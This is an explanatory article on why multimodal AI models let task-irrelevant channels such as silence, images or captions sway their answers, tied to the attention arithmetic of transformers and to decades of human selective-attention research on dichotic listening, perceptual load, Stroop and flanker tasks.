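# Why multimodal models fail to ignore task-irrelevant channels

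## How a multimodal model takes in several channels at once

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts more than one kind of input, usually text together with images, sound or video, and answers in text or speech. Each input stream is a channel. Many tasks, such as a typed arithmetic problem, need only one channel. A channel is task-irrelevant when its content should make no difference to the correct answer, and multimodal models often fail to ignore such channels. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) call this failure modality interference in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*. A plainer name is cross-modal spillover, which occurs when the content or mere presence of one channel changes the answer to a task about another. People have a similar difficulty. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and people can only partly shut out a voice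 or a printed word that has nothing to do with their task.

In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave models typed questions that could be answered from the text alone, then repeated the questions with a few seconds of silence, noise or everyday sound attached. On a set of school arithmetic problems, one model scored 79.15% both without audio and with silence, but about 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong. This percentage is known as the influence rate. Since the totals match, half of those switches, roughly one question in twenty, went from right to wrong when silence was added. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation, because most of the models in the study always chose the most probable next word.

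### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Images and sound must be converted to the same form before the model can use them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Seeing or Knowing?*. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the image into a series of feature vectors, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each feature vector into the format the language model uses for words. These visual tokens join the text tokens in one sequence, and the language model produces its answer from the whole sequence, one token at a time.

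The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes how one of the models in the silence experiment processes sound. The model converts incoming sound into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each band of pitch over time, with 128 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder then condenses the chart to one token for roughly every 40 milliseconds. Five seconds of silence therefore enter the model as about 125 tokens, the same number as five seconds of speech.

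The vision encoder divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 32 × 32, or 1,024, tokens, while a typed question might take up 50.

When a video has sound, the model takes in the visual tokens for each two-second stretch, followed by the audio tokens for the same stretch. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) writes this layout as V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂. The successor model also uses separate encoders and one interleaved sequence, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). Its audio encoder runs at 6.25 steps a second, which reduces five seconds of silence to about 31 tokens.

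In this design the encoders receive only pixels or sound, not the question. Psychologists distinguish early selection, in which people filter an input before working out its meaning, from late selection, in which they filter it only when choosing a response. Without the question, an encoder cannot select early based on the task, so the language model has to do that filtering afterwards.

### How attention mixes the tokens

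The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that processes all the tokens together. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which updates each token's vector separately. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) describe attention in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, and all three are vectors too. To update a token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token it can draw on. Each product is a score, which is high when the query and key match well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The update is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its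 weight.

A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and passes the results to the next layer. If the image comes before the question, the vector for the question's last word can contain some of the image's content after a single layer, and later layers mix the vectors further. Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) point out in *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* that visual and text tokens also go through the same layers, where the same trained weights process both.

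### Why no channel switches off

Softmax gives tokens from every channel some weight, because e raised to any finite score is greater than zero. The exception is a mask, which sets a token's score to minus infinity and so makes its weight exactly zero. Standard language models use a mask to stop tokens from drawing on later ones in the sequence, but a question can still draw on an image placed before it. An engineer can also mask a whole channel, but then the engineer, not the model, has decided that the channel is irrelevant. *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that in attention layers, masking a channel has the same effect as deleting its tokens.

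How much weight an irrelevant channel collects follows from the arithmetic. Suppose that n relevant tokens each score a, and m irrelevant tokens each score b. The irrelevant tokens then receive this share of the total:

m·exp(b) / (n·exp(a) + m·exp(b))

The share is above zero for any finite scores, and it depends only on the ratio of m to n and on the gap between a and b. With an image of 1,000 tokens and a question of 50, equal scores give the image 95% of the weight because it has more tokens. If the text tokens score 4 higher, each gets about 55 times the weight of an image token, but the image as a whole still gets about 27%. A gap of 8 cuts this to about 0.7%, and getting below 0.1% requires a gap of nearly 10. With the same question, the 125 tokens of silence would get about 4% at a gap of 4 and less than 0.1% at a gap of 8.

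Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's Gemma language models and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head. The spread averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, though it was far higher in some heads. If a head with a spread of 5.7 gave every text token its highest score and every image token its lowest, the image would still keep about 6% of the weight. These figures suggest that a uniform gap of 8 is more than a typical head provides, but they are only a rough guide to how models handle pictures, since they come from text models reading code.

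Real scores are also far from uniform. *DRAMA* (2026), a study of models that split an image into 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, reports that the top 1% of image tokens receive about 47% of the attention that goes to the image, and the top 10% receive about 78%. Because softmax exponentiates scores, a few high-scoring patches can outweigh hundreds of low-scoring ones, and an image can receive more attention than its average score would suggest.

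The number of competing inputs also matters in practice. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a small text model pick the one relevant document out of collections of up to 10,000. As the collection grew, that document's share of the attention output in one layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

An instruction such as "ignore the image" only adds a few text tokens to the sequence. Those tokens can change the queries that later tokens produce and so lower the attention scores of the image tokens, but only as far as the model has learned to do this in training. The image tokens' attention weights stay above zero.

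Other functions can exclude a channel completely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) examines entmax, a relative of softmax that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores fall far enough below the highest ones. With the function's parameter α at 1.5, a common setting, and 50 tokens tied for the highest score, a token that scores about 0.28 lower gets zero weight. A model with entmax still has to learn to score an irrelevant channel low, just as a model with softmax does.

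### Attention weight is not influence

In the attention step, a token receives each value multiplied by its weight, so even a heavily weighted value adds little if it is close to zero. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports this in BERT, an early language model. BERT puts large weights on separator marks and punctuation, but the vectors those tokens supply are so small that they contribute little. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in images, where certain patches attract heavy attention whatever the words are about, and removing them hardly affects performance. The 27% in the example above therefore measures how much room the image has to affect the result. The real effect may be much smaller, or larger if the values are large.

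Only an experiment can settle whether an irrelevant channel changes answers. Wang and colleagues replaced the proper image for each question with one from a different question, and the accuracy of 13 models fell a median of 5.0 percentage points below their accuracy with no image, so the models had not simply ignored the mismatched image. The test is a little unfair because the questions came from a benchmark about images, which gave the models some reason to consult whatever image they received.

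An irrelevant channel with a modest share of the weight can still reverse an answer if the model only slightly favored that answer. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images and added unrelated passages of encyclopedia text. For each question they computed a margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The margin with the passage was close to a fixed multiple of the original margin plus a constant. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about which objects a picture contains, the multiple was 0.55 and the constant was −1.05. On this approximation, a "yes" answer stayed "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9.

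The same paper derives this pattern from the way softmax divides attention among tokens. The added tokens shrink the original tokens' contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, and their own contribution fills the remainder. The derivation assumes that the original tokens' scores barely change and that the rest of the network responds roughly in proportion, so it is a plausible sketch of the mechanism, not a proof. It fits the silence experiment, where most answers stayed the same and a minority changed.

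### Conflicting, unrelated and inseparable material

Experiments on irrelevant input differ in what the irrelevant material contains, and a result obtained with one kind need not hold for another.

In a conflict, the irrelevant material points to a specific wrong answer. *Grounding on Request* (Dassen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a purple frog with a caption that describes the frog as green. If a user asks for the colour in the picture, the model should answer "purple". A picture can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Li and colleagues showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image and asked for the main colour of a watermelon's outer shell. The model answered "red". In such errors, the model may be unable to ignore the other channel, or it may be treating that channel as evidence, which is often sensible because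 most captions are accurate.

Unrelated input, such as silence, does not suggest a competing answer. Cai and colleagues added unrelated scientific facts to questions about pictures, and random photographs or blank black or white images to text questions. They tested these separately from descriptions that falsely linked a wrong option to the picture. If a blank image changes a model's answer, the model cannot have been misled by evidence in the image, because there is none. Unrelated input usually reduces accuracy less than conflicting input does, but its effect is easier to interpret.

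In the Stroop task, the best-known test of selective attention in psychology, people see the name of one colour in ink of another, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. The word conflicts with the answer, much as the frog's caption does. But when a model receives the display as a picture, the word and the ink colour share both a channel and tokens. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, the same vector encodes a letter's stroke and its colour. Masking tokens cannot remove the word and keep the ink colour, so the model has to separate the two features within each vector. Failure on such a picture is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could ignore a separate caption or soundtrack.

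### What it would mean to ignore a channel

Successfully ignoring a channel requires task-gated filtering, which means that the model's answer does not change when only the irrelevant channel changes, but the model can still use that channel when another task requires it. Without the second condition, a model that could not process images at all would count as a perfect filter.

Dassen and colleagues turn these conditions into two scores, FLIP and STAY. Each test item has a picture, a caption and a request to follow one of them. For FLIP, the experimenters edit the requested channel, and the model succeeds if it was right before the edit and gives the new right answer afterwards. If the user asks about the picture and the purple frog becomes orange, the answer should become "orange". For STAY, they edit only the other channel, and the model succeeds if it was right before the edit and gives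 the same answer afterwards. If the caption now calls the frog blue, the answer should remain "purple". The picture and caption always disagree after an edit, so a model cannot succeed because the two happen to match. Both scores require a correct first answer, so neither can exceed ordinary accuracy. Any shortfall from accuracy comes from correct answers that did not reliably depend on the requested channel.

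Testing requests in both directions catches a model that reads captions and never uses pictures. Such a model would do well on STAY whenever the user asked about the caption, but it would fail FLIP when the user asked about the picture.

Most experiments with unrelated material check only the first condition, and they count changes in different ways. The influence rate includes answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Cai and colleagues count any change. By either measure, a model with its audio encoder disconnected would get a perfect score in the silence experiment.

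## How people filter, within and across the senses

People who hear a different voice in each ear can follow either one at will, so they can easily keep a channel available for the tasks that need it. It is harder to say whether they can stop that channel from affecting other tasks.

### What listeners notice in a rejected voice

Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, recorded two messages in the same voice on one tape and asked listeners to repeat one of them. Listeners could replay the tape as often as they liked, and they eventually separated the messages almost completely, though some phrases took 10 to 20 attempts. With no difference in voice or location, they had to judge which words were likely to follow which. Cherry then built messages out of clichés from newspaper speeches. Listeners picked out whole clichés but took them about equally from both messages,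 because they couldn't use one cliché to predict the next.

Separating two spoken messages became easy when Cherry sent one to each ear through headphones. Listeners repeated the right-ear message aloud as they heard it, a technique called shadowing, and afterwards could say almost nothing about the other message. Cherry then varied the middle part of the left-ear signal and tested each listener only once, so that nobody knew what the questions would be. Listeners always noticed a pure tone and nearly always noticed a change from a man's voice to a woman's. They recognized normal speech as speech but could not report any of its words, and they did not notice when it changed from English to German. Some mistook speech played backwards for normal speech.

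Broadbent explained such results in 1958 by proposing a filter. In earlier experiments, described in *The Role of Auditory Localization in Attention and Memory Span* (1954), he had played different digits to the two ears at the same time, and people tended to report all the digits from one ear before those from the other. According to the summary of his theory in *Attention* (Deutsch and Deutsch, 1963), the filter picks out a message by a simple physical feature, such as its location or pitch, and passes only that message on for full analysis. This process, called early selection, would save the brain work because it could discard a whole conversation without working out what any of it means.

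One of Cherry's own experiments already gave evidence against a complete block. He played the same recording to both ears with a long delay between them and gradually shortened the delay while the listener shadowed one ear. Nearly everyone noticed that the two messages were the same, usually when the delay was between two and six seconds. They must have recognised at least some words in the ear they were ignoring.

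### Hearing one's own name

Moray (1959), in *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, found a more famous exception. Listeners did not recognise a short list of words that he had played 35 times to the rejected ear, but about a third of them responded to an instruction in that ear if their own name came first. His sample was small, but Wood and Cowan repeated the test in 1995 with tighter controls, and about 35% of their participants noticed their name. Those who did also stumbled in their shadowing just afterwards, which suggests that their attention had briefly moved to the other ear. Röer and Cowan replicated the effect in a preregistered study in 2021.

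Treisman proposed a compromise between blocking and full analysis. In a 1960 experiment, she switched the two messages between the ears partway through. Listeners sometimes followed the message into the wrong ear for a word or so before returning to the ear they were supposed to shadow, more often when the words were easy to predict. Treisman concluded that the filter weakens the rejected message but doesn't block it. Each word in memory has a threshold, the signal strength needed to recognise it. A person's own name has a permanently low threshold, and context temporarily lowers the threshold of a word that is likely to come next, so people can recognise these words from a signal too weak for others.

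Most people in these experiments missed their own name, which attenuation alone does not explain. In 2001, Conway, Cowan and Bunting examined whether working memory capacity, which is how much information a person can hold in mind while using it, could help explain this. Of the people they tested, 20% of those in the top quarter for capacity noticed their name, compared with 65% of those in the bottom quarter. A larger capacity apparently helped people ignore the sound in the other ear rather than monitor both ears.

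Two later studies found no link between working memory capacity and noticing one's own name. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem*, 42 of 81 participants noticed their name, and alcohol made no difference either. That study split participants at the median working memory capacity, which is a weaker comparison than one between the extremes. In *The Cocktail Party Effect in Children*, Röer, Guitard and colleagues tested two opposite predictions: children might notice their names less often because they can take in less at once, or more often because they are worse at suppressing what they do take in. The rates were 29% at about age six, 43% at eight and 25% at almost twelve.

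How often people notice their own name in speech they are ignoring also depends on the procedure. *Are They Calling My Name?* recorded brain activity while people followed one of two stories and then answered questions about it. All but one reported hearing their name in the ignored story, and the name produced a larger brain response than control words did. The familiar figure of one in three therefore applies to a particular shadowing task rather than to ignored speech in general.

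### Late selection and the trouble with proving it

Deutsch and Deutsch went further, arguing that a filter that can let a message through because of its meaning must already contain machinery as complex as normal perception, so it would not reduce processing in the way Broadbent had proposed. They cited findings that unwanted speech interferes more when its content resembles that of the wanted message, and that when a meaningful phrase alternates between the ears, people report the phrase rather than the sequence in either ear. Howarth and Ellis had also found that people recognise their own name more easily than other names in noise, and that the size of this advantage matched results from sleeping people and from listeners shadowing another message. Deutsch and Deutsch took this agreement as a sign that one mechanism recognises names in all three situations.

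In their alternative, the brain analyses every message fully and weights it by importance. Only the most important message controls action and enters memory. They compared this selection to lowering a board over a group of boys. The board touches the tallest boy first, so nobody has to compare the boys in pairs. General arousal sets the minimum weight a message needs, so a sleeping parent may wake to a baby's cry and nothing else. On this view, called late selection, the brains of Cherry's listeners identified words that the listeners then failed to remember or act on.

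Asking listeners afterward what they heard cannot distinguish late selection from early selection, because a listener who never identified a word will give the same answer as one who identified it and immediately forgot it. Researchers therefore turned to indirect measures. In some experiments, words previously paired with an electric shock changed listeners' skin conductance when they occurred in the ignored message. These responses are hard to reconcile with a complete block, but they are consistent with both attenuation and late selection, since a word linked to a shock could easily acquire a low threshold.

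Lachter, Forster and Ruthruff (2004), in *Forty-five years after Broadbent (1958)*, raised a different objection to this evidence. People may have briefly attended to the material they were supposed to ignore, in which case the evidence doesn't show what they identify without attention. The researchers ran five experiments designed to prevent this. Participants decided whether a string of letters was a word, and cues drew their attention to where the string would appear. An irrelevant word appeared elsewhere for about 55 milliseconds before a pattern covered it, too briefly for attention to move there. If participants had identified the irrelevant word, they should have responded faster when the target was the same word. They did not, although the same brief flash did speed up their responses when it appeared where they were attending.

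This was strong support for early selection, but the result did not hold for every task. In 2008 two of the same researchers, with other colleagues, took the same precautions in a task where people named the colour of a bar and ignored a word above or below it. People were 14 milliseconds slower when the word named a different colour than when it named the right one. Even words merely associated with a colour, such as "sky" or "crimson", had an effect of 4 milliseconds, which the spelling of the words could not explain. These effects are tiny, but strict early selection predicts none. The results may differ because the colour experiment repeated the same few concepts, which may have kept their thresholds low, much as Treisman's theory would suggest.

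### Does a demanding task shut distractors out?

Lavie and Tsal suggested in 1994 that the two camps reached different answers because they used different displays. Studies that favoured early selection tended to present people with a lot of material, while studies that favoured late selection often showed one target and one distractor. In their load theory, perception has a limited capacity and automatically uses all of it. An easy task leaves spare capacity, which goes to processing whatever else is present. A task with a high perceptual load uses up the capacity, so people do not perceive the distractor.

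In the standard test, people search for one of two letters, such as X or N, and try to ignore a distractor letter off to the side. The target appears either alone or among several other letters. Researchers measure the congruency effect, which is how much slower or less accurate people are when the distractor and target call for different responses than when they call for the same one. In most studies the effect is clear when the target appears alone and small or absent when it appears among other letters.

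The second part of the theory concerns distractors that people have already perceived. Keeping them from affecting the response requires cognitive control, the ability to maintain current priorities. *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control* (2004) reports that distractors interfered more when people also had to remember something else or coordinate two tasks. Whether a harder task reduces distraction therefore depends on what makes it hard.

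Forster and Lavie, in *High perceptual load makes everybody equal*, gave 61 people a version of the test and a questionnaire about absent-mindedness in everyday life. People who described themselves as easily distracted showed more interference when the load was low, but not when it was high. They later used cartoon characters as distractors in a letter search. The characters did not correspond to any response, yet they slowed people as much as conflicting letters did, and a high load reduced both effects.

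Pictures of famous faces still distract people under high load, when pictures of fruit or musical instruments no longer do. For expert musicians, the instruments remain distracting too. Lavie and colleagues have suggested that faces draw on a separate capacity, whereas others think long familiarity is enough to explain the effect.

### The dilution dispute

Tsal later became one of the theory's main critics. In 2010 he and Benoni pointed out that the usual way to raise the load is to add letters, and that the extra letters might weaken the distractor's effect merely by being there, which they called dilution. To separate the two explanations, they needed a display with many letters and an easy task. As *Perceptual load vs. dilution* describes, they kept all the letters of the crowded display but set the target apart by its colour or position, so that people could find it at once. Load theory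 predicts that the distractor should interfere again because the task is easy, but it did not.

Benoni and Tsal (2013), in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load*, found the same pattern in an experiment that Johnson and colleagues had run for another purpose. People searched for a target letter among five others, which were either all Os or a mixture of letters that resembled the target. In some conditions, a cue showed exactly where the target would appear.

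| Cue to the target's position | Other letters | Average response time | Congruency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All Os | 584 ms | 65 ms |
| None | Mixed | 775 ms | 11 ms |
| Always correct | All Os | 490 ms | 8 ms |
| Always correct | Mixed | 500 ms | 11 ms |

With mixed letters, the cue made the task much easier and cut the average response time by 275 milliseconds, but the congruency effect stayed at 11 milliseconds. Benoni and Tsal therefore argue that the letters, not the difficulty, protected people from the distractor. The results with Os are a problem for both explanations, because the cue reduced the effect from 65 to 8 milliseconds even though the task became easier and the letters stayed the same. Knowing where to look was apparently enough to protect people from the distractor.

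Lavie and Torralbo replied in 2010 that the dilution account rests on a misreading of load theory. They argued that spare capacity did spill over in Tsal and Benoni's easy display, but onto the extra letters, where the experiment could not detect it. When they replaced the neutral letters with ones that called for the wrong response, interference returned. Dilution also cannot easily explain some other evidence for load theory. In 2006 Cartwright-Finch and Lavie briefly showed people a cross and asked either which arm was green or which was slightly longer. The display was the same for both questions, so extra items could not have caused a difference, but people who judged length were 40% to 50% less likely to notice an unexpected square.

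A more basic complaint is that researchers have no independent measure of load. Benoni and Tsal cite a study in which going from one letter to four slowed people down but did not reduce interference from the distractor, which fell only with six letters. The researchers concluded that four letters had not exceeded capacity. In another study, of patients with brain damage, going from two letters to three did not slow responses, but interference fell by almost 200 milliseconds, and the researchers counted three letters as a high load. If researchers use the distractor's effect to decide what counts as high load, no result can contradict the theory.

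Researchers still disagree about how perceptual load affects distraction. *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources* proposes a middle position in which objects compete for representation in the brain, so neutral items weaken a distractor and attention to the target weakens it further. *Attentional Set and Explicit Expectations of Perceptual Load Determine Flanker Interference* (2024) attributes the effect of load to how people prepare for a display they expect to be hard. This fits earlier evidence that the effect disappears when easy and hard displays come in random order. Six experiments published in December 2025 varied the load, the distractor's position and the display's duration, and distractors interfered in all of them, regardless of load.

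In *Distraction Under High Perceptual Load* (Manini, Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2026), distractors stopped slowing people down under high load but still showed signs of capturing their attention. In related work, *Facilitation by Irrelevant Distractors Under High Perceptual Load*, an irrelevant picture even sped up responses. These findings undercut an assumption behind many older experiments, that people haven't perceived a distractor if it doesn't slow them down. Crowded displays do often reduce interference, but perceptual load alone no longer seems enough to explain it.

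### Ignoring another sense

Voices can compete with other voices, and letters with other letters, but distraction also crosses the senses. Memory experiments show that speech can interfere with remembering printed text, even though reading doesn't require hearing. In 1976, Colle and Welsh asked people to remember lists of printed letters in order while a voice read aloud in German, a language the participants did not know. They had no reason to listen and could not understand the speech, but they remembered fewer letters than they did in quiet.

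Jones and colleagues then found that a single repeated syllable disrupts memory only a little, while a series of different syllables disrupts it much more. Jones and Macken reported in 1993 that tones that change in pitch also disrupt memory, whereas a steady tone hardly does. They propose that the brain automatically registers the order of changing sounds, and that this order interferes with rehearsing the letters in sequence. The disruption is largely confined to tasks in which order matters, which supports this explanation. The effect is a clear case of cross-modal spillover from unrelated material, since neither the German passage nor the tones suggested any wrong letter.

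A sudden odd sound, such as one word in a woman's voice after a run of words in a man's, distracts people in a different way from continuously changing sound. Hughes and colleagues compared the two effects in 2013. When they made the printed items harder to see, the odd sound stopped affecting memory, and it affected people with a high working memory capacity less to begin with. Neither factor protected people from continuously changing sound. Concentration seems to help against a sound that grabs attention, but much less against one that occupies a process the task needs.

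Spoken words can also conflict with what a person sees. In 1987, Cowan and Barron had people name printed colours while hearing various kinds of sound, and spoken colour names slowed them down. This added to the interference from conflicting printed words. In 1998, Elliott, Cowan and Valle-Inclán presented one patch of colour at a time with one spoken word, so that they could time each response. A conflicting colour name slowed people more than an unrelated word did. Spoken colour names generally slow people less than printed ones do in the ordinary Stroop task. People must have processed the meaning of the spoken words in these experiments, because a filter that worked only on physical features would treat "red" and an unrelated word alike.

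In the McGurk effect, vision changes what people believe they hear. In 1976, McGurk and MacDonald dubbed the syllable "ba" onto a film of a face saying "ga", and 98% of the adults reported hearing "da", which was in neither channel. People who know about the trick still hear the wrong syllable. Later studies found that some people almost always experience the illusion and others never do. In 2005, Alsius and colleagues found that people experienced it less often while they did a demanding second task, so combining face and voice is not wholly automatic. Lip movements are useful evidence about speech outside the laboratory, so the effect may reflect a sensible habit of combining the senses as much as a failure to filter.

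The Colavita effect is named for a 1974 study in which Colavita asked people to press one key for a light and another for a tone. When he occasionally presented both together, they pressed the light key on 49 of 50 trials in the first experiment, and sometimes said they had not noticed the tone. Both signals were relevant, so the experiment measured which sense dominates, not how well people ignore one. Still, the result suggests that vision and hearing do not compete equally, and that a finding about ignoring sound may not apply to ignoring pictures.

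Visual load can make people miss sounds. In 2011, Macdonald and Lavie adapted the task with the cross and played a brief tone on the last trial. When people had to judge a subtle difference in the length of the cross's arms, 79% failed to notice the tone, significantly more than when they judged colour. Macdonald and Lavie called this inattentional deafness. The result implies that vision and hearing share some capacity.

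Other experiments point the opposite way. In 2001 Rees and colleagues varied the difficulty of a listening task while irrelevant dots moved on a screen, and the brain's response to the motion stayed the same. Tellinghuisen and Nowak found in 2003 that a harder visual search removed interference from irrelevant pictures but increased interference from irrelevant sounds. In 2012 Jacoby and colleagues found that a harder listening task increased the brain's response to an irrelevant pattern on a screen. One explanation is that people need cognitive control to suppress another sense, and a demanding task leaves less of it available. Noticing a faint, unexpected tone is also a different outcome from suffering interference from a sound, so a harder task could plausibly make people notice fewer tones while increasing the interference.

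### What each theory predicts for a system that filters

People in these experiments blocked much of what they were told to ignore, but how much depended on the task and the person. None of the theories explains all the results, though each makes predictions that researchers could test on any system that takes in relevant and irrelevant material together.

If a system selects early, the physical properties of an irrelevant channel may affect its answers, but the meaning should not. For example, replacing an irrelevant English sentence with a German one in the same voice should make no difference. If the system instead attenuates irrelevant channels, most of their content should have little effect, except for items that the system is primed to detect or that the relevant channel makes likely. Irrelevant text on the same subject as the question should then do more harm than text on another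 subject.

A system that selects late should represent the meaning of a channel as fully when told to ignore it as when told to use it. It should make mistakes mainly when the irrelevant material supports a competing response. Answers alone cannot show whether a system selects late, because the irrelevant channel would not change any answer under either a perfect early filter or a perfect late one. An experimenter would have to measure the system's intermediate computations. Research on irrelevant sound shows that material can also impair performance without supporting a competing answer, if it engages an operation that the task depends on.

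Experimenters can distinguish load theory from dilution by varying perceptual difficulty and the amount of neutral material separately. Load theory predicts that making the relevant material harder to perceive should reduce interference even when nothing is added to the display, whereas the dilution account predicts that adding neutral material should reduce it even when the task stays easy.

It is unclear how load theory would apply to a standard transformer, which puts every token through the same layers however hard the question is, and so has no spare capacity that a demanding question could use up. Dilution has a closer counterpart in softmax, where extra neutral tokens reduce the weight on a distractor. However, they reduce the weight on the relevant tokens in the same proportion, so the distractor's weight relative to those tokens does not change.

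## Stroop, flanker and automaticity in people

In the Stroop task, the relevant and irrelevant information belong to the same object, so people cannot look away from what they should ignore. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, printed the words red, blue, green, brown and purple on sheets of 100, each in one of the other four colours. One group of students read the words aloud and ignored the ink colours, while another group named the ink colours and ignored the words. For comparison, the first group also read the same words in black, and the second named plain coloured squares. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reports the original times and those from a repeat of the experiment 50 years later.

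| Task | Experimenter | People | Plain sheet | Conflicting sheet | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the words | Stroop | 70 | 41.0 s | 43.3 s | 6% |
| Read the words | MacLeod | 50 | 41.2 s | 41.6 s | 1% |
| Name the colours | Stroop | 100 | 63.3 s | 110.3 s | 74% |
| Name the colours | MacLeod | 40 | 59.8 s | 102.3 s | 71% |

Conflicting ink colors slowed reading by 2.3 seconds, which Stroop considered too small a difference to be reliable. It was about 2.5 standard errors, enough to be statistically significant by today's usual standard, but it nearly vanished in MacLeod's replication. The reading and ink-naming tasks used the same sheet of words in conflicting colors, and only the instructions differed. People could not ignore the words when naming the ink, although they could ignore the ink almost perfectly when reading.

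Later experimenters timed responses to one word at a time and added words that matched their ink colour, which Stroop never used. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) reports that people take about 350 to 450 milliseconds to read a colour word and 550 to 650 to name a colour. A conflicting word usually adds about 100 milliseconds to colour naming, and a matching word shortens it by 20 to 50.

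A word can interfere even when it doesn't name a possible answer. Risko (2006) describes a 1964 experiment by Klein in which interference grew as the word was more strongly connected to the colours. Words that only suggest a colour, such as "lake", also slow people down. In 1985, Dunbar had people name pictures of five animals with a word printed on each picture. They took 657 milliseconds in the control condition, 748 when the word named an animal outside the set of five, and 781 when it named another animal in the set. So most of the interference in that experiment did not depend on the word being a possible response.

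Words also interfere when they are separate from the colour, as with the coloured bars described earlier, though the effect is sometimes less than half as large as when the word itself is coloured. This version more closely resembles a picture with a separate caption, because people could in principle use the word's position to ignore it.

### Letters beside the target

Eriksen and Eriksen's flanker task, introduced in 1974, tests how well people can select a target by its position. People moved a lever one way for H and K and the other way for S and C. The target always appeared just above a central cross, so nobody had to search for it, and people knew that the letters on either side were irrelevant. The two responses conflict when an H appears between two Ss, but not when it appears between two Ks, which share its response.

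Laberge and Hartley report that responses were about 80 milliseconds slower with conflicting flankers than with compatible ones when the gap between letters was 0.06 degrees of visual angle. At a gap of one degree, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, the difference was about 20 milliseconds. Eriksen and Eriksen concluded that people cannot avoid processing letters within about a degree of the target, and must hold back their response until they can tell which letter is in the target position. However, letters further from the centre of gaze are also harder to see, so the effect of distance does not reflect attention alone.

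Even compatible flankers slowed people more when they were close to the target, so some of the slowing from nearby letters did not depend on a conflict between responses. The congruency effect does not include this slowing, because it compares two displays that both have flankers.

In a later version of the task, experimenters recorded electrical activity in the muscles of both arms. When the flankers conflicted with the target, people often responded correctly with one hand while muscles in the other arm also became active. They had evidently processed the irrelevant letters far enough to prepare a movement, which fits late selection, although they rarely completed the wrong movement.

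Colour, like distance, can help people separate a target from its neighbours. Harms and Bundesen (1983) found in *Color segregation and selective attention in a nonsearch task* that flankers interfered less when they differed from the target in colour, even though the colour did not indicate which letter was the target. The benefit disappeared in a second experiment, which encouraged people to divide their attention between the target and the flankers. Miller found in 1987 that interference also depended on how consistently particular flankers had appeared with each response. People had learned to treat the flankers as clues, so some interference may come from using information that has proved helpful.

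### What psychologists meant by "automatic"

An old explanation for Stroop's result is that adults have read so many words that they can't help reading them. Cattell had already noticed in 1886 that people read words faster than they name colours. He attributed this to frequent practice, which he thought had made reading automatic, while naming a colour still required voluntary effort.

Posner and Snyder in 1975, and Shiffrin and Schneider in 1977, turned this distinction into a theory. An automatic process is fast, needs no attention and can run without intention, while a controlled process is slower, needs attention and starts only when a person chooses to do the task. Long practice can make a controlled process automatic, especially when the same stimulus always calls for the same response. Posner and Snyder applied the theory to the Stroop task by assuming that reading is automatic, that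 colour naming is controlled, and that conflicting results from two processes slow one of them down. In their account, words interfere with colour naming because people read them without choosing to, but ink colour does not interfere with reading because people who are reading never start naming it.

Speed alone could not explain why words interfere with naming colours but colours do not interfere with reading words. If words interfered only because people finish reading them first, showing the colour early enough should reverse the effect. Glaser and Glaser tried this in 1982 and found that a colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared 400 milliseconds before the word.

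Researchers came to use interference patterns to test for automaticity. If process A is faster than process B and interferes with it, but B does not interfere with A, then A is automatic and B is controlled. By this test, colour naming is controlled. However, the test is valid only if a process remains automatic or controlled regardless of what it competes with.

### Practice can reverse the interference

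MacLeod and Dunbar challenged that assumption in 1988. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names, so that one shape was "red", for example, and another was "green". They then showed the shapes in conflicting colours and asked people to name either the shape or the colour. Cohen and colleagues summarise the results after different amounts of practice:

| Practice naming shapes | Trials per shape | Effect of colours on naming shapes | Effect of shapes on naming colours |
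|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72 | Large interference | None |
| 5 days | 504 | Interference | Interference |
| 20 days | 2,520 | Little or none | Large interference |

On the first day, colour naming met the test for an automatic process. It was more than 100 milliseconds faster than shape naming and interfered with it, while shape naming did not interfere with colour naming. By the twentieth day the roles had reversed, although people had practised naming the shapes and had not unlearned the colours. MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree and that interference depends on how practised each process is relative to the other. Gregoire (2019), in *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity*, likewise finds that interference depends on the process being disrupted as well as the one disrupting it.

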